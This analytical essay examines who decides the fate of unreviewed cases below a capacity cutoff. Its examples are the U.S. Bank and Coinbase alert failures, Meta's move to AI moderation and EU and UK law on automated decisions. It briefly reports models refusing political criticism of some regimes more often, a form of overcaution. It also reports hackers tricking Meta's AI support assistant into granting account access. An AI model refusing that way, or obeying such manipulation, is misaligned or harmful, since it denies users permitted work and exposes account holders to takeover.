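In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new version would list when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft from the member states' Council that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

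The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply. The Court of Justice has since strengthened one of the rights that follow from them, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Such an explanation would be useful to someone whose report went unread, but they would first have to show that Article 22 covers them.

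Britain has moved further towards allowing automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A company must tell people about significant automated decisions, and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. According to Inside Privacy, a general ban remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* criticised that distinction while the law was still a bill, because a decision can do serious harm whatever kind of data it uses.

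On 31 March, the ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The new Article 22A makes it easier to say when human involvement is too slight to count, but it does not settle whether leaving a report unread is a decision at all.

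The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that make and use AI. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses that the Act lists individually. The Parliament approved the amending law in June, as it announced in *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

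Even then, those duties will apply to few of these queues. The list includes systems that prioritize emergency calls, which are true ranked queues. It does not include content moderation, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act regulates how companies design and organise their systems, not what happened in an individual case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in a 2025 paper on human oversight that adding a person to a process does not ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

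### Preparation, inaction and impossible duties

Defenders of ranking can argue that triage only prepares for decisions. This is persuasive for the top 100 reports, since reviewers examine each one and reject most of them. The Court of Justice refused to call SCHUFA's score preparatory because OQ would then have been unable to get an explanation from either company. That reason is specific to a case with three parties, and it doesn't apply to a platform that runs both the model and the review team. But the argument fails for the other 900 reports, because the ranking is not followed by any decision it could prepare for.

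A better reply is that doing nothing is not a decision about anyone. Billions of unreported posts stay up on Facebook each month, and it would be strange to say that the company had made a decision about each one. US banking rules also distinguish inaction from judgement, since an unread alert does not start the deadline for filing a suspicious activity report.

A user's report differs from an ordinary post because the user has asked the platform to act. If the system closes the report automatically, the user gets the same result as if a reviewer had read it and refused. The EU's Digital Services Act already treats such a refusal as a decision in another setting, by letting users appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. The payment queue also involves more than inaction, because the bank's software authorised the payment before anyone could review it. Inaction therefore looks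 most like a decision when a rule closes someone's request, and least like one when an alert remains unread and the bank could still return to it.

That makes the view a convincing account of what happens to closed reports, but it gives the people who made them little legal help. Article 22 would protect a job applicant who was never considered far more readily than a user whose report nobody read.

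Article 22 does not require an organisation to review every case, which answers the practical objection that none could. It permits automated decisions under its exceptions, provided that people have safeguards, and the British version permits them more widely. An organisation must usually offer human intervention to those who ask for it, which is much less work than reading every case.

Unless the platform adds reviewers, each review it grants on request replaces the review of a report that the model ranked higher. Suppose the users behind 5% of the 900 unread reports ask for a person to look. Those 45 requests would take nearly half of the next day's 100 reviews, and if that day's reports were like the first day's, reviewers would reach only rank 55. They would miss the roughly 9 harmful posts in ranks 56 to 100. If the requests were typical of unread reports, they would contain only one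 harmful post. The platform would find as many harmful posts as before only if about one request in five were justified. However, a right to human review also protects individuals who would otherwise have no recourse, so the number of posts caught is not its only measure.

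## The view that whoever limits the staff makes the decision

Requests for human review compete with other reports only because someone has limited reviews to 100 a day. On the third view, whoever set that limit decided what would happen to the reports left unread. The model ranks the reports but doesn't determine how far down the list reviewers will get. A harmful post at rank 150 stays up if staff can review 100 reports a day and will probably come down if they can review 200, even though its score is the same.

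US bank supervisors apply this view. They allow banks to rank alerts but hold managers responsible for where investigation stops. Their best-documented case is against U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest retail banks. The evidence is in *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rules against money laundering.

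### A fixed number of alerts each month

U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called Searchspace. From at least 2009 until July 2014, it configured the program to produce a set number of alerts each month. Searchspace ran 22 queries, or rules for finding signs of money laundering, and the bank capped the six that generated the most alerts. An account could match a capped query and still produce no alert because it ranked too low to fit within the limit.

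These limits worked much like a capacity cutoff, except that the cases below them never entered a queue. A platform with too few reviewers has a list of unread reports, at least until it closes them. At U.S. Bank, the program held back the extra alerts, so much of the shortage of investigators never appeared as a backlog.

For most of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It still had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Human resources and compliance staff complained that investigators' pay was below the market rate and that competitors were hiring them away. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that the workload was growing for "staff that already is stretched dangerously thin". The officer projected 47% more alerts and 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, and asked again in April 2010 to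 discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer instead set the amount of monitoring to match the existing staff.

An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of query alerts the team worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and added, "This is a risk item." FinCEN concluded that the bank kept the caps so that it could employ fewer people. This is unusually direct evidence for the third view, because it shows managers setting the cutoff to fit the staffing they had already chosen.

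Some of the suspicious activity went unexamined for other reasons. If an account had produced an alert in the past 90 days, the queries could not produce another, however suspicious its new transactions were. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. The bank's automated monitoring also excluded money transfers that people without accounts made at its branches. Employees referred some of these transfers for review, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the referrals until June 2013. A consultant for the bank tested a sample of them and concluded that this neglect had led the bank to miss about 77 suspicious activity reports (SARs) between June 2009 and December 2011. More investigators could have read the referrals, but they would have seen the suppressed alerts and unreferred transfers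 only if someone had also changed the software.

### Testing just below the line

The bank knew what its caps caused it to miss because it ran below-threshold tests from 2007 to April 2012. Staff sampled cases just below an alert threshold, which nobody would normally have investigated, and investigators reviewed them as if they were ordinary alerts. If many of the cases were suspicious, the threshold was too strict, and the bank could lower it to let more alerts through.

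The test works because it examines the cases that the next investigator to be hired would read. Suppose that investigators review 40 cases from just below the line and file SARs on two of them. Extending the line by 100 cases would then produce about five more reports, and managers might reasonably decide that the work was not worthwhile. If they file on 20 of the 40, the same extension would produce about 50. (The rate will usually fall further down the list, so a sample near the line cannot show how much the bank is missing altogether.)

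In November 2011, U.S. Bank's staff calculated that over the past year an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a SAR. A SAR records a suspicion, so this does not mean that half of the transactions were criminal. In the data that Naser Eddin and colleagues studied, more than 97% of the alerted accounts were false alarms. Those data came from a different bank and were counted differently, but the contrast suggests that U.S. Bank had stopped investigating long before the work became unproductive.

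Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. In 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer had already warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to work more alerts. In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps. FinCEN found that the bank stopped the tests because they showed it was failing to deal with a continuing problem.

The tests help answer the objection, raised earlier against the triage view, that managers do not consider particular cases. U.S. Bank's managers had not considered them either, but they knew that about half of the cases just below the line would justify a report. By keeping the line where it was, they came much closer to deciding those cases than managers do when they set an ordinary budget.

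### The look-back and the penalties

The bank later reviewed old transactions to find what it had missed. These look-backs covered 1.7 billion transactions in deposit accounts and about 900,000 others, and produced more than 24,000 alerts that nobody had reviewed. As a result, the bank filed 2,121 late SARs.

| What the look-back examined | Late SARs | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
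| Queries | 541 | over $90 million |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |
| All look-backs | 2,121 | over $700 million |

FinCEN attributes the reports in the first two rows to alert suppression. These 1,528 reports, on more than $318 million, make up 72% of the late reports but less than half of the money. The figures are incomplete because each look-back covered only six-month periods within years of deficient monitoring. The consultant who tested the referrals also sampled 68 accounts that had matched queries in 2013 but fallen below the limits. In 26 of them (38%), the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity.

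The authorities announced their penalties in February 2018. U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back criminal charges while a company meets certain conditions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $75 million penalty. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty but required only $70 million to be paid directly, because it counted the parent's payment towards the rest. Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the total at more than $613 million, allowing for such overlaps. FinCEN's director said that the bank had chosen to cap alerts "rather than to increase capacity".

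It is harder to say which person at the bank made that choice. The anti-money-laundering officer asked for more staff, and the chief compliance officer did not provide them. In 2013, employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the bank's weaknesses, but the chief compliance officer removed any mention of the caps. The chief executive, who had the most power over the budget, may therefore not have known about them.

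In 2020, FinCEN personally fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's chief operational risk officer from June 2012 to June 2014, $450,000. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and that the OCC had repeatedly warned the bank against basing caps on the size of its staff. It also said the bank employed too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts. ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, reported that some people thought the fine might be illegal, because only anti-money-laundering officers and the board are technically accountable for such failures. FinCEN held LaFontaine responsible for not doing enough about a staff shortage he had been warned about, whether or not he had set the original limit.

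### Risk may set the line, but staffing may not

A bank still does not have to investigate everything. Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, banks should direct "more attention and resources" towards higher-risk customers and activities than towards lower-risk ones. A bank that does so will leave many low-risk transactions unexamined. FinCEN criticized U.S. Bank for setting fixed numerical limits instead of monitoring according to risk.

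Suppose that at each of two banks, 1,000 accounts a month match a monitoring rule, and investigators examine the top 300. The first bank has sampled the accounts below that point, found that only one in 50 leads to a SAR, and recorded why it stops there. The second bank, like U.S. Bank, stops where its investigators reach capacity, although half of the accounts it samples just below the cutoff lead to SARs.

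If the number of matching accounts doubled in a busy month, the first bank would need enough investigators for 600 accounts, while the second would still examine 300. Supervisors expect a bank to choose something like a score threshold and then hire enough people to apply it. They object when managers present a capacity cutoff as a judgement about risk.

The examiners' guidance described earlier warns banks against tailoring the volume of alerts "solely" to existing staff, so staffing can still have some influence, and a bank can consider cost alongside risk. U.S. Bank's penalties also covered more than staffing. The OCC had told the bank in 2008 and 2010 that it needed a proper independent check of Searchspace, but the manager who ran the program wrote the reviews himself and had a colleague sign them without testing anything. The authorities held the bank responsible for its software as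 well as its budget, so the case does not show that the software had no part in deciding which transactions went unexamined.

### What happens without a cap

A company that sets no cap and hires too few people accumulates a backlog. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had 25 times as much transaction activity in November 2021 as in January 2020, according to Payments Dive. By the end of 2021, it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023). The law firm White & Case summarizes the causes as a failure to predict or manage the growth in alerts and a lack of compliance staff in *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*.

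Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to clear the backlog. Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures* reports that an audit firm checked a group of about 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared, and that more than half failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled. Review capacity therefore depends on training and supervision as well as the number of people, and a company that waits until it has a crisis may not be able to buy much of either. (How extra staff compare with greater accuracy is a separate calculation.)

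The company agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and to spend another $50 million on compliance over two years. It was penalized even though it had not capped its alerts, because leaving alerts for months also delays the suspicious activity reports that should follow from them. But anyone with access to the system could count the backlog, which was an advantage over U.S. Bank's caps. U.S. Bank had to search 1.7 billion old transactions to reconstruct alerts that its software had never produced.

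Managers judged by the size of the backlog have a reason to prefer a cap. Automatic closure, such as Meta's practice of closing unread reports after 48 hours, can also keep the queue short without anyone reading the cases. US supervisors prohibit caps based on staffing, so a shortage of investigators has to appear as a backlog that the board and examiners can see.

Coinbase also fits the third view less well than U.S. Bank does. The company grew faster than its compliance department, and staff did not get to some of the alerts. Nobody there appears to have chosen a cutoff and then defended it against contrary evidence. To say that managers "decided" the unread cases is to treat a failure to plan as a decision. New York did not need to settle that point, because the company had to have an adequate monitoring system either way.

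### The rules proposed in 2026

The US government has since moved to give banks more freedom in using their compliance staff. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department would seek to let banks explicitly "de-prioritize lower risks." A year later, FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), that would write the 2020 Act's instruction on resources into regulation. FinCEN (2026) says the changes would move banks away from a "check-the-box" exercise.

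The proposal replaces one from 2024, which said only that a bank should take higher-risk and lower-risk customers into account when using its resources. Commenters objected that under this wording, examiners might still penalize a bank for moving staff away from lower-risk work. The new version uses the Act's language, and FinCEN says examiners should not second-guess a bank's reasonable choices about resources.

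The distinction between ranking by risk and cutting review to fit the staff would remain. Examiners would check whether a bank allocates resources based on a reasonably designed assessment of its risks, and whether it knows, or should know, of resource problems that could stop it from carrying out its programme. FinCEN lists material backlogs among the possible warning signs. Its examples of failure include controls that staff no longer perform consistently because resources have become inadequate, and monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. It also says that a bank's programme is not reasonably designed if testing reveals a high-risk activity and the bank keeps treating it as low risk. U.S. Bank's conduct would fit these descriptions closely.

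But enforcement would be weaker. Once a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN and the supervisors acting under its authority could take significant action under the rule only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Supervisors would usually have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before acting. A bank that limited a single query to save money, and called this a judgement about risk, might well escape a penalty.

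The proposal also lets banks choose how they assess their risks. A bank that never samples below its review cutoff would have less evidence against it than one that samples and ignores the results. The words "should know" reduce that advantage, but an examiner would have to show what the bank would have found if it had looked.

These changes are not yet in force. On 26 October 2026, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the federal agencies' rules, including a matching one that the Federal Reserve issued in July, as proposals. FinCEN plans to give banks 12 months to comply after issuing a final rule. Its further proposal of 17 November covers only how banks identify the owners of business customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

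### The banks' reply

Banks can answer that most of the extra work would be wasted. U.S. Bank's look-backs produced roughly one SAR for every 11 alerts, even though they concentrated on known weaknesses. The authorities also have to spend time on every SAR. If banks file large numbers of doubtful ones, the authorities face a ranked queue of their own, and a useful report may go unread. FinCEN partly accepts this argument. In October 2025, it and the banking agencies issued guidance on SARs to discourage work that produces nothing law enforcement needs.

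No bank has an unlimited budget either, and the 2020 Act requires regulators to consider that banks are spending private money partly for the public's benefit. FinCEN acknowledges in its proposal that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* predicts some relief from what it calls the "ever-increasing weight" of compliance.

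This is a good reply to anyone who treats each unread alert as a failure by management. It is a much weaker defense of U.S. Bank, whose own tests had shown that the next cases in line were worth investigating. The work was not obviously unaffordable, either. If each of the 24,000 look-back alerts had taken two hours to investigate, the total would have been 48,000 hours, or a year's work for about 27 people. Adding that many people would have nearly doubled the team, but the bank had more than 70,000 employees. Keeping up for the whole period would have taken more people, since the look-backs covered only part of it.

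Whoever limits the staff is more clearly responsible for missed cases just below the cutoff than for those far below it. In the platform example, doubling the staff brings 10 of the 20 unseen harmful posts within reach. The other 10 are scattered among the remaining 800 reports, and the platform would need up to ten times its original staff to be sure of reaching them all. A modest budget increase would have been enough to reach the post at rank 150, so it is reasonable to blame whoever refused it. No realistic budget would have reached a post at rank 900. A better model might have moved that post into the top 100 with the same staff, because the model determines which reports go unread once managers have set the number.

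## The view that machine reviewers can remove the cutoff

Rankings and staffing limits matter only while reviewers are scarce, and the newest of the four positions holds that reviewers need not be scarce. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, can judge a post against the platform's written rules, and a company can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for. In the earlier example, the staff caught 27 of the 50 harmful posts. An equally accurate machine reviewer that read all 1,000 reports would catch 45. Meta (2026) similarly says its new systems can "increase capacity in any language based on need".

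Anyone who holds this view gives up the claim that people make the decisions. If software reads the report at rank 400 and leaves the post up, it is fairly clear that the software made the decision.

### Meta's change of reviewers

Meta moved towards machine review in stages. In early 2025, according to TechRound, its language models were already removing apparently harmless posts from reviewers' queues when the models were confident enough. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company as writing that year that it was beginning to see these models outperform people in "select policy areas". In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced systems would take on much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among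 the companies that had supplied reviewers. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

The Financial Times reported that by June, language models at Meta had taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarize the newspaper's findings. Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, instead applies the 90% to content review as a whole. Insiders told the Financial Times that the main purpose was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies this and says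 the reason is quality.

Machines can replace reviewers without reading any of the reports those reviewers never reached. If a machine takes over 50 of the platform's 100 daily reviews and the platform lets half its reviewers go, 900 reports still go unread. The 50% and 90% figures both describe work that people used to do, so they don't show that the cutoff has moved.

Other figures suggest that the new systems do catch more. In early tests, one of them stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that language models closed "enforcement gaps" on nudity. Nudity's share of viewed content on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

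But Meta was also changing how it measures that share. It said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in the measurement. It also reported that nudity on Instagram had appeared to rise, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because new training and procedures for reviewers had changed how they labelled the samples. A change in labelling can evidently shift the figure by as much as the improvement Meta credits to its models.

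### What "13% fewer mistakes" can hide

Meta's most quoted result is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) outlines the method. The company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently does better than current methods. The outline doesn't give the number of cases, the mix of languages or a definition of a mistake, so it is unclear whether the 13% covers only posts wrongly removed or also harmful posts wrongly left up.

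In the platform example, a reviewer who found 10% more violations in the top 100 reports would catch about 30 instead of 27. Reviewing the other 900 reports could catch as many as 20 more. The argument for machine review therefore depends much more on coverage than on accuracy. Tests on the kind of post that people already review provide little evidence of how well a machine would review the rest, because the ranking model has already scored harmful posts far down the queue as harmless, and a second model may make the same error.

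Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users then find it harder than before to reach anyone who can help. The employees described "skeleton teams", but summaries of the Guardian article differ on their size. Harrison Dupré writes that some have half or two-thirds of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds.

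The second summary also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The increase is weak evidence about AI, since it could also come from political events or from more people contacting the group.

The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose that for every 100 mistakes human reviewers made in the tests, 90 were on posts in English and 10 were on posts in other languages. A model that made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in the other languages would make 72 and 15, or 87 in all. That is 13% fewer overall, but the results would be much worse for everyone who doesn't write in English. Separate results for each language would show whether both are right.

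### Agents for bank alerts

Banks have begun to give alerts to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). If research took up an investigator's whole day, halving it would have the same effect as doubling the staff. In the platform example, that would move the cutoff from rank 100 to rank 200 and leave 800 reports unread. To remove the cutoff, the bank would have to let the agent close alerts on its own.

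Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a language-model system that recommends dismissing an alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case to a full investigation. They measured its choice of cases to escalate with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of deserving cases that it escalates) and has a maximum of 1. They compared the system with fixed rules, conventional machine-learning models and a language model working alone.

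The researchers built two safeguards into their own system. They gave its language model evidence, such as the customer's history, the transactions and the bank's policies, and required it to cite an item for each claim. They also added counterfactual checks, which change one fact, for instance by deleting a payment link to a high-risk counterparty, and test whether the recommendation and the stated reasons change as they should. The full system scored 0.62, the best result in the study. If its precision and recall were equal, a bank that relied on it would examine every alert and still fail to escalate 38% of those that deserved it. The data were synthetic, because banks rarely share real transactions, so the rate at a real bank could be higher or lower.

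Bank supervisors want banks to use AI but keep human investigators. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (HKMA, 2026), from Hong Kong's bank regulator, describes banks' plans through 2027 to use AI to detect risk and to sort and investigate alerts. It warns that banks that do not adapt will be "overwhelmed by threats and noise". But it leaves responsibility with senior managers and boards, who must be able to explain how they prevent over-reliance on the software, and it asks for proof that AI improves detection as well as saving time. It also reports that more than half of financial institutions say they use AI in risk work, while fewer than a third have fully integrated arrangements for governing their models. According to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026), regulators in the United States and Europe were also scrutinizing banks' AI agents by October.

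### The limit moves to escalations and appeals

A company that runs a machine reviewer can promise to examine every case, but whether every case can reach a person still depends on how many people it employs.

Suppose the machine reads all 1,000 of the platform's reports. It passes 50 doubtful ones to people and removes 60 posts itself, and users appeal half of those removals. People now have 80 cases to review. The original staff, with time for 100, could handle them all. A team cut by half can review 50 and leaves 30 unread every day, and a team cut by two-thirds leaves 47. The smaller teams therefore face a capacity cutoff again, this time among cases that are harder than the average report and often already under appeal.

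The company must then choose an order for those 80 cases, and it will probably use a model to do so. The financial technology firm FIS is building an agent for money-laundering investigations with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and expects BMO and Amalgamated Bank to be among the first users. According to O'Donoghue (2026), the agent gathers evidence across a bank's systems and highlights the higher-risk cases for review. This is the companies' own account rather than a test of the product, but the design again gives human investigators a ranking.

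The machine's confidence also determines which cases it escalates. A post that it misclassifies with complete confidence will not be among the 50 doubtful cases. A person will then review the post only if someone appeals (a later section covers how well appeals work), and the target of a threatening post may not know that there was a decision to appeal. In a ranked queue, the equivalent is a harmful post with a very low score.

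Human time is also limited at later stages of review. The Living Library quotes a commentator, Adams, who argues that AI-driven enforcement has so enlarged the Oversight Board's task that it needs more members or much more support. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that the hard part for banks used to be getting information quickly, but success now depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust the machine's output. If so, the scarce resource is now the skill to question a finished report on an alert, rather than the time to read alerts.

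### The same mistake a thousand times

When many people review posts, their mistakes are partly independent. If 1,000 posts repeat the same ironic phrase and ten reviewers, each right 80% of the time, divide them up, about 800 will be judged correctly. The other 200 will get a different verdict from identical posts, which gives users grounds for complaint and managers a reason to look again. A model that is right about 90% of posts in general, but classifies this phrase as literal, gets all 1,000 wrong. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but they are concentrated among people who use that phrase, and there are no conflicting verdicts to reveal them.

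Meta has had failures of this kind with older technology. It keeps banks of banned images and automatically removes posts that match them. In a case that the Oversight Board decided in 2022, someone at Meta had wrongly added a cartoon to one of these banks, and the software repeated the error by removing posts that contained it. According to the Verge's account of the decision, 215 people appealed, and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

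More recent failures follow the same pattern. For a very brief period in late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Hutchinson reports that in 2026, hackers tricked the company's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The assistant doesn't moderate posts, but the episode shows how often one weakness can be exploited when every request goes to the same system.

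Checking one model with another would help only if they make different mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found that many major models share a reluctance to criticise certain governments, which applications built on them could pass on. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as similar requests about more democratic ones. The study tested how models write text, not how they moderate it, so it doesn't establish that the same models would wrongly remove such criticism.

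Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they work from the same rules and training. A model's repeated error is also easier to fix, because engineers can correct one model in a day, whereas retraining thousands of reviewers takes far longer. But someone has to notice the error first, and Meta is reducing the number of people who might. heise online reports that Meta's models also learned from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. With fewer reviewers, there will be fewer new decisions for training the models on slang or conflicts that arose after they were built.

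### Against a tired reviewer

Defenders of machine review reply that critics are comparing it with an ideal reviewer. The Facebook figures given earlier work out at about 130 reviews per person per day, or less than four minutes each in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who has watched graphic violence for hours and gives a post a few seconds may protect its author less well than a good model would. Without machine review, some users had no competent reader at all. Meta's earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and it says the new ones cover those spoken by 98% of people online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, accept much of this. They say the possible benefits include better moderation in neglected languages, a scale that people cannot match and relief for reviewers, but warn that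 the models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

This view is a strong reply to anyone who wants a person to glance at every post. It doesn't justify cutting the teams that handle escalations and appeals, because a machine that took over the routine cases would give those people more time for the difficult ones. Whether machine review is better in practice depends on how platforms use the savings.

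Meta's published comparison tests a model against a reviewer, but a decisive one would compare the whole old system with the whole new one. Experts who had seen neither system's verdict would judge a random sample of reports from the entire queue, including those below the old cutoff, with enough in each language to compare. Every harmful post that the old system left unread would count against it. The new system would be tested with the staff it actually has left, and every escalation or appeal that no one opened would count against it. The experts would count harmful posts left up separately from harmless posts taken down, and record how many similar posts shared each mistake and how long it lasted after the first successful appeal. Aswad and colleagues have urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, which would provide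 part of the answer.

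## What is missed below the cutoff, and how it can be measured

How much a low rank matters depends on how many of the unread cases are harmful. The platform example assumes 20 in 900, but a real platform doesn't know the number, because it has to examine a report to find out whether the report was justified.

### Reports that expired and reports that software rejected

The Facebook post that mocked a beaten Syrian activist is a clear case of harm that nobody reviewed. It went up in May 2021, and the three reports that Meta closed after 48 hours came in February 2023. According to the Oversight Board, the post had about 20,000 views in about two years, roughly 30 a day, so it would probably have scored low on spread, one of Meta's ranking factors. The user had also reported it as incitement to violence, but it broke the rule on bullying. The Board suspected that Meta gives bullying violations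 low priority and asked for regional figures on how it enforces that rule, the only one of the Board's 11 questions that Meta did not answer.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes a different failure. In summer 2024, riots broke out in Britain after a false rumour that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls in Southport. One Facebook post called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Another showed a giant white man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place to gather. A third showed Muslim men, one of them with a knife, chasing a crying toddler. Users reported all three, but Meta's software classified them as within the rules and also handled the appeals. Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected the cases in December, according to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), by which time the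 riots had been over for four months.

These failures need different remedies. The reports about the activist expired while waiting for a reviewer, so more staff or a higher rank could have gotten them reviewed. Software had already answered the reports from the riots, so extra reviewers would have made no difference unless Meta also changed the rule for which reports people see.

Human reviewers can also miss violations. When Meta's staff finally examined the riot posts, they removed the one about mosques but decided that both images could stay. The Board overruled them on the images and blamed guidance that reviewers seem to apply too formulaically. Review alone would therefore have removed only one of the three posts. Anyone counting misses has to decide first whose judgement defines a miss.

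The riot posts also had small audiences. Two had more than 1,000 views, and the one with the meeting place had fewer. A ranking that multiplies severity by predicted views, as Meta's does, will tend to put such posts below milder ones that are going viral, unless the constant that protects posts with small audiences is large. Ranking this way is sensible when harm grows with the number of viewers, but it works badly for a call to gather, which can do harm by reaching only the people who will turn up, or a threat, which can do harm by reaching only its target.

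### Why these cases give no rate

The Board's cases prove that Meta misses posts, but they can't be used to estimate how many. A case reaches the Board only if a user notices the post, reports it and appeals, and the Board then picks that appeal because it raises an important question. The Board could have ended up with the same four posts whether Meta had missed a thousand others that year or ten million.

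One figure from inside Meta comes closer to a rate. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, citing Reuters, says that in 2023 Meta "ignored or incorrectly rejected" 96% of about 100,000 valid scam reports from users. Notebookcheck gives the 100,000 as a weekly number. Meta replied that the documents behind the story gave a "selective view". Even if the 96% is accurate, it combines reports that nobody read with reports that a person or system read and got wrong, so we can't use it to work out how much of the problem came from the cutoff.

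Meta's published error rate counts content it wrongly removed, not harmful content it missed. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A platform that never removed anything would have an error rate of zero, however much harmful content it left up.

### A model that learns only from reviewed cases

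The missing information also limits what the model can learn. Researchers call labels selective when they know the true outcome only for cases that someone chose to examine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others, explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial, so a model that predicts failure to appear can learn only from defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a model that ranks a queue gets labels only from the cases that looked worst.

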